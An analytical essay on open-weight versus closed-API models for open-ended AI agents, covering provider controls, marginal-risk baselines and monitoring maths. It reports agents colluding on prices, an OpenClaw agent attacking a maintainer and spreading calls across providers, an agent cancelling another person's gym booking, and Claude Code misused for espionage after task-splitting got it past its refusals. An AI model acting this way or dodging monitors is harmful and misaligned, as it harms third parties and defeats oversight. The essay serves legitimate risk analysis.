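# Open-Weight Models, Closed APIs and Open-Ended AI Agents: What Restraint Openness Gives Up

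## What is being compared, and what marginal risk means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and change it. Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private. Outsiders use the model through a closed API (application programming interface), sending requests over the internet to the company's servers, which send back answers.

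People have argued about publishing weights since at least February 2019, when OpenAI, worried mostly about disinformation, began releasing its GPT-2 language models in stages, smallest first. It found no evidence of misuse during the release. In March 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA models under a non-commercial licence. The weights soon leaked, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history, and most of the argument it surveys concerns what a person could get a model to produce: phishing emails, malware, fake images, directions for making a pathogen. An AI agent that is given a goal and left alone raises the somewhat different question of how much restraint disappears when the agent's model is open.

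### A goal with no finishing point

An open-ended agent is an AI system that keeps choosing and taking actions towards a goal with no built-in end point. Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an AI system to "make this shop earn as much as it can". The system can always adjust another price or negotiate with another supplier, and no amount of earnings would complete the task. By contrast, an instruction to reorder forty cans of cola is complete once the cans are on their way.

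A language model can't do this by itself, because it only takes in text and produces text. The rest comes from an agent framework, ordinary software that gives the model tools and a memory and calls it in a loop. Auto-GPT was an early example, and OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are later ones. In each turn of the loop, the framework assembles a text containing the goal, the agent's notes and the latest news from the shop, and sends it to the model. The model's reply specifies a tool and how to use it, for example to email a wholesaler for a quote. The framework sends the email, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent seems to persist only because the framework stores its notes and calls the model again.

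Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, has built a simulation of this shop. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. According to the news site The Decoder, one run takes about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and five to ten hours, or about one call every nine to eighteen seconds. In one run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to get its machine stocked, sent a string of increasingly alarmed emails and then, at message 245 of 1,076, gave formal notice that the business was about to close. The loop kept running, and by message 311 the agent was writing an emergency email about unauthorised fees on a business it now treated as shut. The successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's entry on the test, a model's score is its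 money balance at the end.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small store in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instruction ("Your task is to generate profits from it") and lists the tools the framework supplied, including note-taking, web search and Slack messaging with customers. The shop lost money, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) update on the second phase.

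The same kind of agent loop can run either an open-weight or a closed model. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. The models began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

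Leaving the steps to the agent demands a more capable model, and in *NIBench* (2026) it hurt open-weight models more than closed ones. The benchmark tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks in one agent framework, with and without a written protocol. Without the protocol, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.09 for the closed models and 0.38 for the open ones. The gap between the best closed and the best open model roughly doubled, from 0.149 to 0.291. But the open models were served locally, and the two top scorers among them had 122 billion and 27 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1. Bigger open models might well have lost less.

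### Four routes to a model

The shop's owner can connect the framework to a model in four ways:

- Closed API. Every call goes to the company that trained the model and keeps the weights.
- Open weights hosted by their developer. DeepSeek publishes its weights and also sells access to the same models on its own servers.
- Open weights hosted by a third party. Companies such as Together, or Amazon through its Bedrock service, serve published models for a fee.
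- Self-hosting. The owner downloads the weights and runs them on hardware they own or rent, with no model provider in between.

Cost pushes people towards hosted models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that the eight top-end graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000 at early-2025 prices, before servers and electricity. DeepSeek's own API charged at most $0.27 per million input tokens. A 25-million-token shop run would therefore cost about $7 if nearly all of the tokens were input, as they usually are when an agent rereads its own history in a loop. Renting machines by the hour is an intermediate option, and small models can run on a personal computer, though they are worse at running a shop. Many users of large open models therefore presumably still reach them through a company.

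### What a provider can do, and where

A company that serves a model can control an agent running on it in six ways: refusing requests, limiting the rate of use, monitoring traffic, closing accounts, patching the model and withdrawing it.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) divides the toolkit more finely and includes some measures specifically for agents: limits on tool use, forced session resets, and "autonomy limits" that keep a model from setting itself new sub-goals in a loop. It also describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company raises its cap on prompts per hour. Agents in the style of Auto-GPT, which used to stall several minutes into each hour, become usable, and start-ups sell them widely. Journalists then discover agents running a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government, and the company restores the cap for everyone except pre-approved,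 safety-critical customers. The arithmetic behind the scenario is sound, since a vending run needs 200 to 400 calls an hour and a cap of fifty would cripple it.

The controls survive unevenly across the four routes:

| Control | Closed API | Open weights, developer's servers | Open weights, third party's servers | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Trained refusals plus filters | Trained refusals plus filters | Trained refusals, plus filters if the host adds them | Trained refusals, until the user removes them |
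| Limit rate | Yes | Yes | The host can | No |
| Monitor | Yes | Yes | The host can; the developer sees nothing by default | No |
| Close accounts | Yes | Yes, but the user can take the model elsewhere | The host can, with the same way out | No |
| Patch | For every user at once | On those servers only | If the host adopts the new version | If the user adopts it |
| Withdraw | Yes | The service, not the copies | The host can stop serving; copies remain | No |

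Refusal is the only control that partly remains when a model's weights are released, because some of it comes from training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that anyone holding the model can trivially switch off external filters, and that fine-tuning (further training) can remove the trained refusals too. They illustrate the last two rows of the table with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, but restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not roll back its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in this way, and by the time they wrote, that model had over three million downloads a month.

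On the two hosted routes, the host has most of the powers of a closed provider, except that a customer it bans can keep using the identical model elsewhere. A customer banned from a closed API may open another account or go to a competitor, but can't take the model along. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) still calls distribution platforms and downstream deployers the main remaining levers once the weights are out. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so it is partly a weight publisher's own account of what it gives up. It also describes how Z.AI postponed that loss with GLM-5.3. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last, so the model was in effect closed until then.

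External controls are restraints that don't depend on who serves the model. They include the cost of hardware, the defences of the systems an agent acts on, the rules of online platforms, and the law. The shop agent, for example, might face a spam filter at the wholesaler, a fraud check at the payment company, a marketplace's conditions for sellers, and the rules against price-fixing. A self-hoster who rents machines also needs a cloud account, which the provider can close, although the provider doesn't necessarily see what the model is writing.

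### One leak against a continuing service

Much of the thinking about open weights grew up around dangerous knowledge, and agents differ from it in ways that change the sums.

A closed model's safeguards have to fail only once for someone to get directions for making a pathogen. A user can rephrase the question a hundred times, and if the safeguards stop each attempt with 99 per cent probability, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. The provider can close the account afterwards, but the user will still have the directions.

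With an agent, repetition helps the provider. Let $q$ be the chance that the provider notices something wrong on any single call. Over $n$ calls the chance that it notices at least once is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand, the provider has about an 86 per cent chance of noticing at least once during the 2,000 calls of a vending run. Closing the account halfway through would stop the rest of the run. The figure is too high, because it treats the calls as independent, and a disguise that works on call 10 will probably work on call 1,000 too. Noticing also does little good if nobody acts on it or if the user returns the next day under another name. Still, the provider gets many chances to stop a run, whereas a single missed request can be enough for a user to obtain dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish output filters, which suit dangerous biological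 or chemical designs, from frequency limits, which suit harms that depend on scale.

Unlike a saved document, an agent also needs computing power for as long as it runs. Its actions are visible to others, because it writes to suppliers, places orders and moves money, and anyone it deals with can become suspicious and complain.

The existing technology to compare against also differs. For dangerous knowledge, it is the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two early-2024 studies in which access to language models didn't significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack. For running a shop, it is a hired person or an ordinary program, and the program can be hard to beat. In *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which agents manage vending machines across several sites, four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock controller.

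When the weights are published, a user has to obtain the model only once, rather than request a service each time. After the download, a self-hosted agent makes no further calls to a provider, so $n$ in the formula is zero. The agent still needs hardware and is still exposed to everyone it deals with.

### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. The baseline for measuring it is the situation without the release. Kapoor and 24 co-authors built a framework for estimating marginal risk. They come from universities, civil society and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models.

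"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" starts from five properties that set open models apart. Access is broader, since restrictions on who may download the weights are hard to enforce. Users can customise the model more deeply, including by training away its refusals. They can adapt and run it locally, without sending data to anyone. The developer can't take the model back, or monitor or moderate its use. The properties that worry people are largely the ones that bring the benefits. For example, running a model locally keeps data private, which helps both a hospital that must keep patient records in-house and a fraudster.

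The assessment itself has six steps. Take a shop agent whose owner is happy for it to post fake reviews of the rival across the street:

1. Identify the threat. Who would do this, how, and with what resources?
2. Establish the existing risk. How many fake reviews do people already post without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences. How many of those does the review site catch, and does the law deter anyone?
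4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does the open model produce more reviews, or reviews that slip past those defences more easily?
5. Ask how easy it is to defend against the new risk. Could the site improve its detection, perhaps with the same model?
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. A phishing study did not test whether the emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems. A malware study did not include a comparison with closed models that users had jailbroken (tricked out of their refusals), and a study of biological weapons did not include one with information already on the internet. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step. They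 add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't establish by itself that open models increased the risk. In their own two worked cases, they found the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images made without consent. The finding on software vulnerabilities describes models as of February 2024.

They also warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer. A company may not use the controls it has, or may use them badly, and they cite research in which fine-tuning through a company's own API overrode a closed model's safeguards. Two years later, Tse and colleagues likewise find the contrast between open and closed models "less clean in practice".

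The framework has a gap for open-ended agents. It covers intentional misuse and, in a footnote, sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. An agent that fixes prices with its rivals when its owner asked only for profit is not a clear case of misuse, nor does it require a takeover. Tse and colleagues also leave out loss of control, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is a fair reading of a thin literature, but it is weak reassurance. They also explain at length that developers can't see how their models are used after release, so evidence would be hard to find either way.

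### One release, three baselines

The choice of baseline can decide the answer before anyone collects data. Go back to the fake reviews and suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody publishes a new open-weight model on which the agent posts 1,000 reviews a week for ten weeks. Marginal risk is a difference:

$$M = H_{\text{with release}} - H_{\text{baseline}}$$

where $H$ is the harm, here counted in reviews, so the first term is 10,000.

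| Baseline | What happens without the release | Reviews without it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed APIs as advertised | The provider refuses the first request and closes the account | 0 | 10,000 |
| Closed APIs as actually run | The provider notices after six weeks | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Open models already published | An older open model does the job a little more slowly, at 900 a week | 9,000 | 1,000 |

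The new model is the same in every row. People who agree on every fact about the release may still call it reckless or harmless, depending on which row they have in mind. External controls reduce all of the figures. If the review site deletes 95 per cent of fakes, whatever their origin, the marginal risks fall to 500, 200 and 50.

Each baseline has a weakness. Closed APIs as advertised may set a standard that no provider meets. Closed APIs as run are the fairest comparison for a person choosing between routes today, but outsiders rarely know how many bad accounts a provider misses. Every open release raises the baseline of already published open models for the next one, so small increases in risk can add up while each looks acceptable on its own. The gap between this baseline and the best closed models depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the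 release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss before its release, compares the model with three open-weight models already in circulation (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. The o3 version serves as an upper bound on what an adversary could get out of a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It is a sensible stand-in for a closed API when the risk is dangerous knowledge, since one successful jailbreak may be enough, but it leaves out the rate limits, monitoring and account closures that could slow or stop an open-ended agent running for weeks.

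## Open-ended agents on closed APIs: ChaosGPT in 2023, OpenClaw in 2026

In April 2023, an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to destroy humanity. It was a modified copy of Auto-GPT and used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Every decision it made therefore went through OpenAI, which could have stopped it.

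The user gave ChaosGPT five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. Only the first could be completed. Auto-GPT normally waits for its user to approve each action, but this user had switched on "continuous mode". According to Know Your Meme, the program in this mode acts, criticises the result and then acts on new prompts of its own. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT* quotes the on-screen warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

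ChaosGPT searched Google for nuclear weapons, saved what it found, and tweeted about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever made. It also tried to recruit other AI agents. According to press accounts at the time, one declined to research weapons, and ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. A video of its activity drew over 119,000 views in a week, but the only harm it did was to post some ominous tweets.

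Twitter appears to have ended the public part of the experiment by suspending the account later that month. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any action, though it could have quietly closed the user's access. If it did not act, an external control worked while the provider's controls went unused, in about as easy a case as a provider could hope for. Every call would have sent OpenAI the words "destroy humanity", which a simple text filter could have caught. OpenAI may have seen no reason to act, since GPT-3.5 could not have come close to achieving ChaosGPT's goals.

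### A framework that changes models mid-task

By 2026, agents of this kind were doing practical tasks. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, clears inboxes, books restaurants and checks users in for flights, following instructions they send through WhatsApp or Slack. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, launched it in November 2025 and joined OpenAI in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes his wish that OpenClaw stay open source, which concerns the framework's code rather than the model behind it.

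*Agents Unleashed*, a guide to the OpenClaw framework, lists the few text files that hold an agent's character and memory. Both the user and the agent can edit them. SOUL.md contains the rules for the agent's behaviour, and HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions on when and how to connect to different applications. The heartbeat makes the agent open-ended in practice, because it lets the agent start work without being asked.

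The default models in that guide are Claude Opus, which is closed, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which is open-weight. A user can switch models mid-session with one typed command, including, according to OpenClaw's documentation, to a model on their own machine. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to run the framework on a self-hosted model. An earlier introduction to OpenClaw recommended a closed model, Claude Opus 4.6, through an Anthropic subscription, partly because it better resisted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or email that it will read. The project's FAQ also warns about prompt injection with small models.

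Users can also make the switching automatic by naming a primary model and a list of fallbacks. According to a tutorial by Datawhale, OpenClaw switches when the primary model is down or rate-limited. It first tries any other logins the user has with the same provider, then the fallbacks in order. So when a closed provider slows an agent down, the agent can carry on at full speed with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on its owner's computer. The same would presumably happen if the provider closed the user's account. The provider can still limit what it serves, but that no longer limits the agent.

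### How much of OpenClaw runs on open models

OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives customers access to many companies' models through a single API, handles only part of OpenClaw's traffic. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed the ten models that received the most tokens from OpenClaw users over a month in late 2026, about 8.5 trillion tokens in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the only model on the list from a closed American developer, came tenth with 125 billion, or 1.5 per cent of that total. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Nvidia, which all publish weights, supplied 46 per cent. The remaining 52 per cent went to Step 5 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their Chinese developers have published weights before but may not do so for every release, and the word "Preview" is a reason for caution about the first of these models.

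The ranking in OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* covers only traffic through OpenRouter and excludes requests that users keep private, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw had abandoned closed models. It leaves out anyone who connects OpenClaw to a Claude subscription or runs DeepSeek on their own hardware, and so misses a good deal of both closed and open model use. Most of the open-model use it does count is of hosted open weights, where a company still handles every call.

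Token counts also make cheap models look more prominent than spending does. CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, a snapshot from April 2026 across many agent applications, reports that the cheap Step 3.5 Flash processed 4 trillion tokens that month for $623,000, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed 2.6 trillion for $16.7 million. Whether closed models were behind or far ahead that month therefore depends on whether use is measured in tokens or spending. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (2026), found that open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in a single week, counting the models it names, but adds that they are still a fraction of all AI use.

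So there is no reliable overall share, but the figures show that a great many people already run agents on open-weight models for ordinary chores.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed-up to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal because it came from an AI agent and the project had reserved the task for people. Within about 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

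Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The attack was about 1,100 words long. Activity data from GitHub, the site where the agent submitted its code, showed that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. It wrote an apology later in the same period, but the attack stayed up.

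The agent's operator then came forward anonymously. The operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, to set its own reminders for nearly everything, and to blog often. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. The agent's soul file called it a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down". The file's only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and it contained no jailbreak. The operator couldn't say when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

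All of this depends on the claims of a person nobody has identified. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person wrote it and posed as an AI. Willison (2026) also had doubts at the time about how autonomous the agent was. Whether the operator directed the attack matters for assessing risk. If so, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and a provider would have been looking for a malicious user. If the agent acted without direction, as Shambaugh thought most likely, there was no malicious user to find.

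Shambaugh reports that the agent switched between several models from several providers, "such that no one company had the full picture". This is the detail most relevant to closed APIs, but the phrase is his paraphrase, although press accounts repeated it as fact. The passages he quotes from the operator don't name any of the models, so some may have been open-weight. It also isn't clear whether the operator meant to avoid scrutiny or just liked to try different models.

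### What several providers do to monitoring

Splitting an agent's calls among several companies may do little to hide it. In the earlier example of 2,000 calls, each with a one in a thousand chance that the provider notices something wrong, the chance that somebody notices stays at 86 per cent when the calls are divided among four companies with equally good monitoring. OpenClaw also builds its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, from the agent's own files, so a company that served even one session could probably have read the soul file. Whichever company served the call that wrote the attack also had its full text.

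Stopping the agent is another matter. With one provider, the first notice can end the run. With $k$ providers and automatic fallback, each notice removes one company from the list, and the run ends only after $k$ of them. The number of notices in $n$ calls roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean $nq$, so the chance of stopping the agent before it finishes is about

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} e^{-nq}\,\frac{(nq)^i}{i!}.$$

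Here $nq$ is 2. The probability that the run is stopped is 86 per cent with one provider on the list, 59 per cent with two, 32 per cent with three and 14 per cent with four. These figures overstate the providers' chances because they assume that every notice immediately leads to a ban. If the last model on the list is self-hosted, the probability is zero, however good the other companies' monitoring is.

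Some kinds of monitoring also depend on viewing many calls together. A single request to look up a programmer's past contributions is unremarkable. A company that saw the rejection, the research into Shambaugh and the draft in sequence would have much more reason for suspicion, but splitting the work among providers can keep any one of them from seeing the whole sequence. Providers could address this by telling one another about suspicious agents, though someone who hosts their own model has no provider to take part.

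No model company is known to have acted against MJ Rathbun. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and its GitHub account became inactive around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. According to readers' comments on The Shamblog, bystanders tried to use a provider's control themselves by filling the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Claude models refuse to respond. This could work only if the agent used Claude, and its main observed effect may have been to stop Shambaugh's own chatbots from researching the affair.

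### Limits on running all day

Anthropic has put limits on continuous agents twice, and both times it explained them by cost and capacity.

On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying subscribers, to begin on 28 August alongside the existing five-hour limits. In an email reproduced by tankenmate (2025) in *Anthropic introduces new weekly limits for paid subs*, the company said the limits would affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. It blamed account sharing, the reselling of access, and people running Claude "24/7 in the background", which was straining capacity for everyone else. In posts quoted by Willison (2025), the company mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". According to VentureBeat, many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing most users for the habits of a few.

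The 2026 rules applied to agent frameworks. On 4 April, Claude's Pro and Max subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, and Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party frameworks within weeks. Users could still run OpenClaw on Claude but had to pay separately, at up to 50 times their previous monthly cost according to The Next Web (2026). In an email to customers quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, Anthropic blamed the "outsized strain on our systems". In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, one self-described demanding user reports costs of $25 to $50 a day.

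Anthropic soon softened this. According to the technology site KOCPC, OpenClaw's documentation carried a note in late April that Anthropic's staff had allowed subscribers to connect the framework again through Anthropic's own command-line tool. In May Anthropic announced a separate monthly allowance of "Agent SDK" credits for programs such as OpenClaw, which VentureBeat called a major reversal. According to OpenClaw's documentation, command-line use would draw first on this allowance from 15 June, then on further credits at standard API prices if the subscriber had enabled them.

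These rules are about who pays, and a customer with an API key could run an agent on Claude all day at full price, as OpenClaw's documentation recommended for long-running installations. *Deployment Corrections* describes a different kind of limit, a cap on prompts per hour that a company would tighten because agents were doing harm. Anthropic's limits may have accidentally reduced harm a little, since $25 a day will discourage a hobbyist with a "social experiment". But that is about $9,000 a year, which wouldn't discourage a business or a competent criminal.

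A limit based on price also pushes users towards cheaper models. In CodeSOTA's snapshot, a million input tokens cost $3 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10 cents on Step 3.5 Flash. It is unknown how many people switched for this reason. No Claude model made OpenClaw's top ten in OpenRouter's late-2026 ranking, but that doesn't show that Claude subscribers switched, because OpenRouter's figures had never included them.

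### Do closed providers refuse open-ended goals?

Companies that sell access to closed models mostly don't block open-ended agents, and they don't claim to. Anthropic gave Claude a shop and told it to make profits. The company also wrote about people running Claude Code around the clock, saying "These uses are remarkable and we want to enable them". Selling agents that work for longer without supervision is a large part of the business.

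Neither Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, nor OpenAI's, as revised in October 2025, forbids giving an agent a goal with no finishing point or requires anyone to check on an agent once it is running. Anthropic's applies the same prohibitions to agents as to any other use and adds explicit bans on breaking into computers and networks. OpenAI's forbids automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as credit, employment and medicine, without human review, but this doesn't cover an agent that fixes bugs or runs a vending machine. Both policies allowed MJ Rathbun's assignment. The attack on Shambaugh arguably broke their rules on harassment, but by then the agent had been running for eight hours.

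A model can refuse only what it recognises as harmful, and most steps towards a bad outcome look like ordinary tasks. Rathbun had to read a discussion, look up a programmer's history, write an opinionated blog post and upload a file. Thousands of people ask for each of these every day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such request in 10,000 belongs to a harmful run, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than one in a hundred of the blocked requests would be harmful, and no company would keep such a filter for long. Even the 90 per cent figure assumes that the text contains some sign of harm, but the harm often depends on a fact the request leaves out, such as whether the accusations in the blog post are true.

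A model can also fail to refuse when the evidence is in plain view. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, that had discovered that an Australian gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, then told its user that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The model knew that the booking belonged to somebody else. A person would call this queue-jumping at best, but the model apparently treated it as one more step in getting its user into a class.

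A provider can catch such things only by watching what an agent does over many calls. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it uncovered an espionage campaign run through Claude Code. An agent whose operator means no harm is harder to detect, because its account looks like an ordinary customer's until something goes wrong.

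## Detection and bans: the espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that some customers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. It spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the operation and closed accounts as it found them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. No provider is known to have intervened in this way against ChaosGPT or MJ Rathbun.

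### What the agents did and what people did

A campaign began when an operator entered a target. The group's own software then split the attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several instances of Claude, stored the results and moved on to the next stage. Most of the tools were standard open-source ones, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators got past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers and giving it tasks that each looked innocent on their own.

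Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Copying and sorting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

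These estimates rest on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which only Anthropic can see. The company first announced a peak of thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, played down the campaign's autonomy. He thought it would have needed about ten people without AI, but people still built the software, which was the hardest part. Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before testing them. It also made up results, including passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check them. The logged activity was on weekdays, mostly from nine to six, whereas MJ Rathbun had worked through the night.

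So GTG-1002's agents had less autonomy than the shop agent. The campaign as a whole was still open-ended, because there is always another organisation to break into.

### Complaints about the evidence

Security specialists complained that the report gave them nothing they could use. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* scored it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out on LinkedIn that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of the attacking computers) that help one victim recognise an intruder another has already encountered. According to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the omission left other organisations unable to tell whether the same group had attacked them. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf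 and that defenders could already detect them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but objected that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which tasks ordinary tools would have done just as well.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to release them to the public. Sharing them this way is reasonable for a large technology firm but doesn't much help a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement. Anthropic has since changed its practice, though not necessarily because of the criticism. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes internet addresses and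 domain names for many of them.

Easterly's objection still stands, because the whole account comes only from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and that its monitoring works. But the dispute is mostly about how new and how autonomous the campaign was, and much less about whether Anthropic found and closed the accounts.

### What monitoring achieved, and what it came too late for

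Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a provider's chance of noticing something grows with the number of calls.

After detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts, told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and went to the authorities. It improved the classifiers (automatic filters) that detect hacking and began work on a system to catch autonomous attacks earlier. It also published the report, without which the public would presumably not know about GTG-1002. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, each of these steps would have depended on a target noticing the intrusion on its own. Even then, that target would have had little reason to suspect that the group had targeted about 29 others.

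But monitoring did not prevent the successful intrusions. The group had copied data before Anthropic banned its accounts, and the bans could not recover that data. In Anthropic's database example, Claude also created a new user account as a back door, which a ban does not remove from the victim's network. The group appears to have handed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

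The group also kept its software, which the operators could have connected to another company's model or to an open one. Claude had documented each stage of the attacks in files that, according to Anthropic, helped the operators resume after interruptions, and these files could also have helped them resume after a ban. Anthropic does not say whether the operators switched models, and it could hardly know, since it sees only the use of Claude. It also does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic took days or months to detect it.

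### How long an agent runs

A simple model shows what such monitoring might be worth. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for GTG-1002. Suppose the provider stops an agent at a rate of $p$ per day, and everything else (the targets' defences, the police, the hardware bill, the operator's boredom) stops it at a rate of $q$. If something has a one in ten chance of happening each day, it takes about ten days to happen on average, and when either of two things can end a run, their rates add up. The expected length of a run is therefore

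$$\frac{1}{p+q} \text{ days on a closed API,} \qquad \frac{1}{q} \text{ days when self-hosted.}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, the agent runs for about 9 days on the closed API and 100 days on its owner's hardware. Other values give very different answers:

| Provider's rate $p$ | Everything else $q$ | Closed API | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9 days | 100 days |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 days | 10 days |
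| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 days | 100 days |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 91 days | 100 days |

Self-hosting lengthens the run by a factor of $1 + p/q$, so losing the provider matters most when the provider monitors closely and little else would stop the agent. If the provider barely monitors, as in the last row, the agent runs for almost as long on a closed API as it would self-hosted.

How much harm the extra days do depends on what the agent is doing. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The profiles had instructions never to disclose that they were automated. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the fraud. An operation like this harms more people every day, so stopping it a week earlier spares many people.

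The same report describes much faster break-ins, which took two or three hours. With $p = 0.1$, the provider has only about a 1 per cent chance of intervening within three hours. To have an even chance, it would need to stop such agents after a little over four hours on average. Monitoring that works over days can reduce the number of victims of fast intrusions, but it will rarely protect the first one.

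### Coming back after a ban

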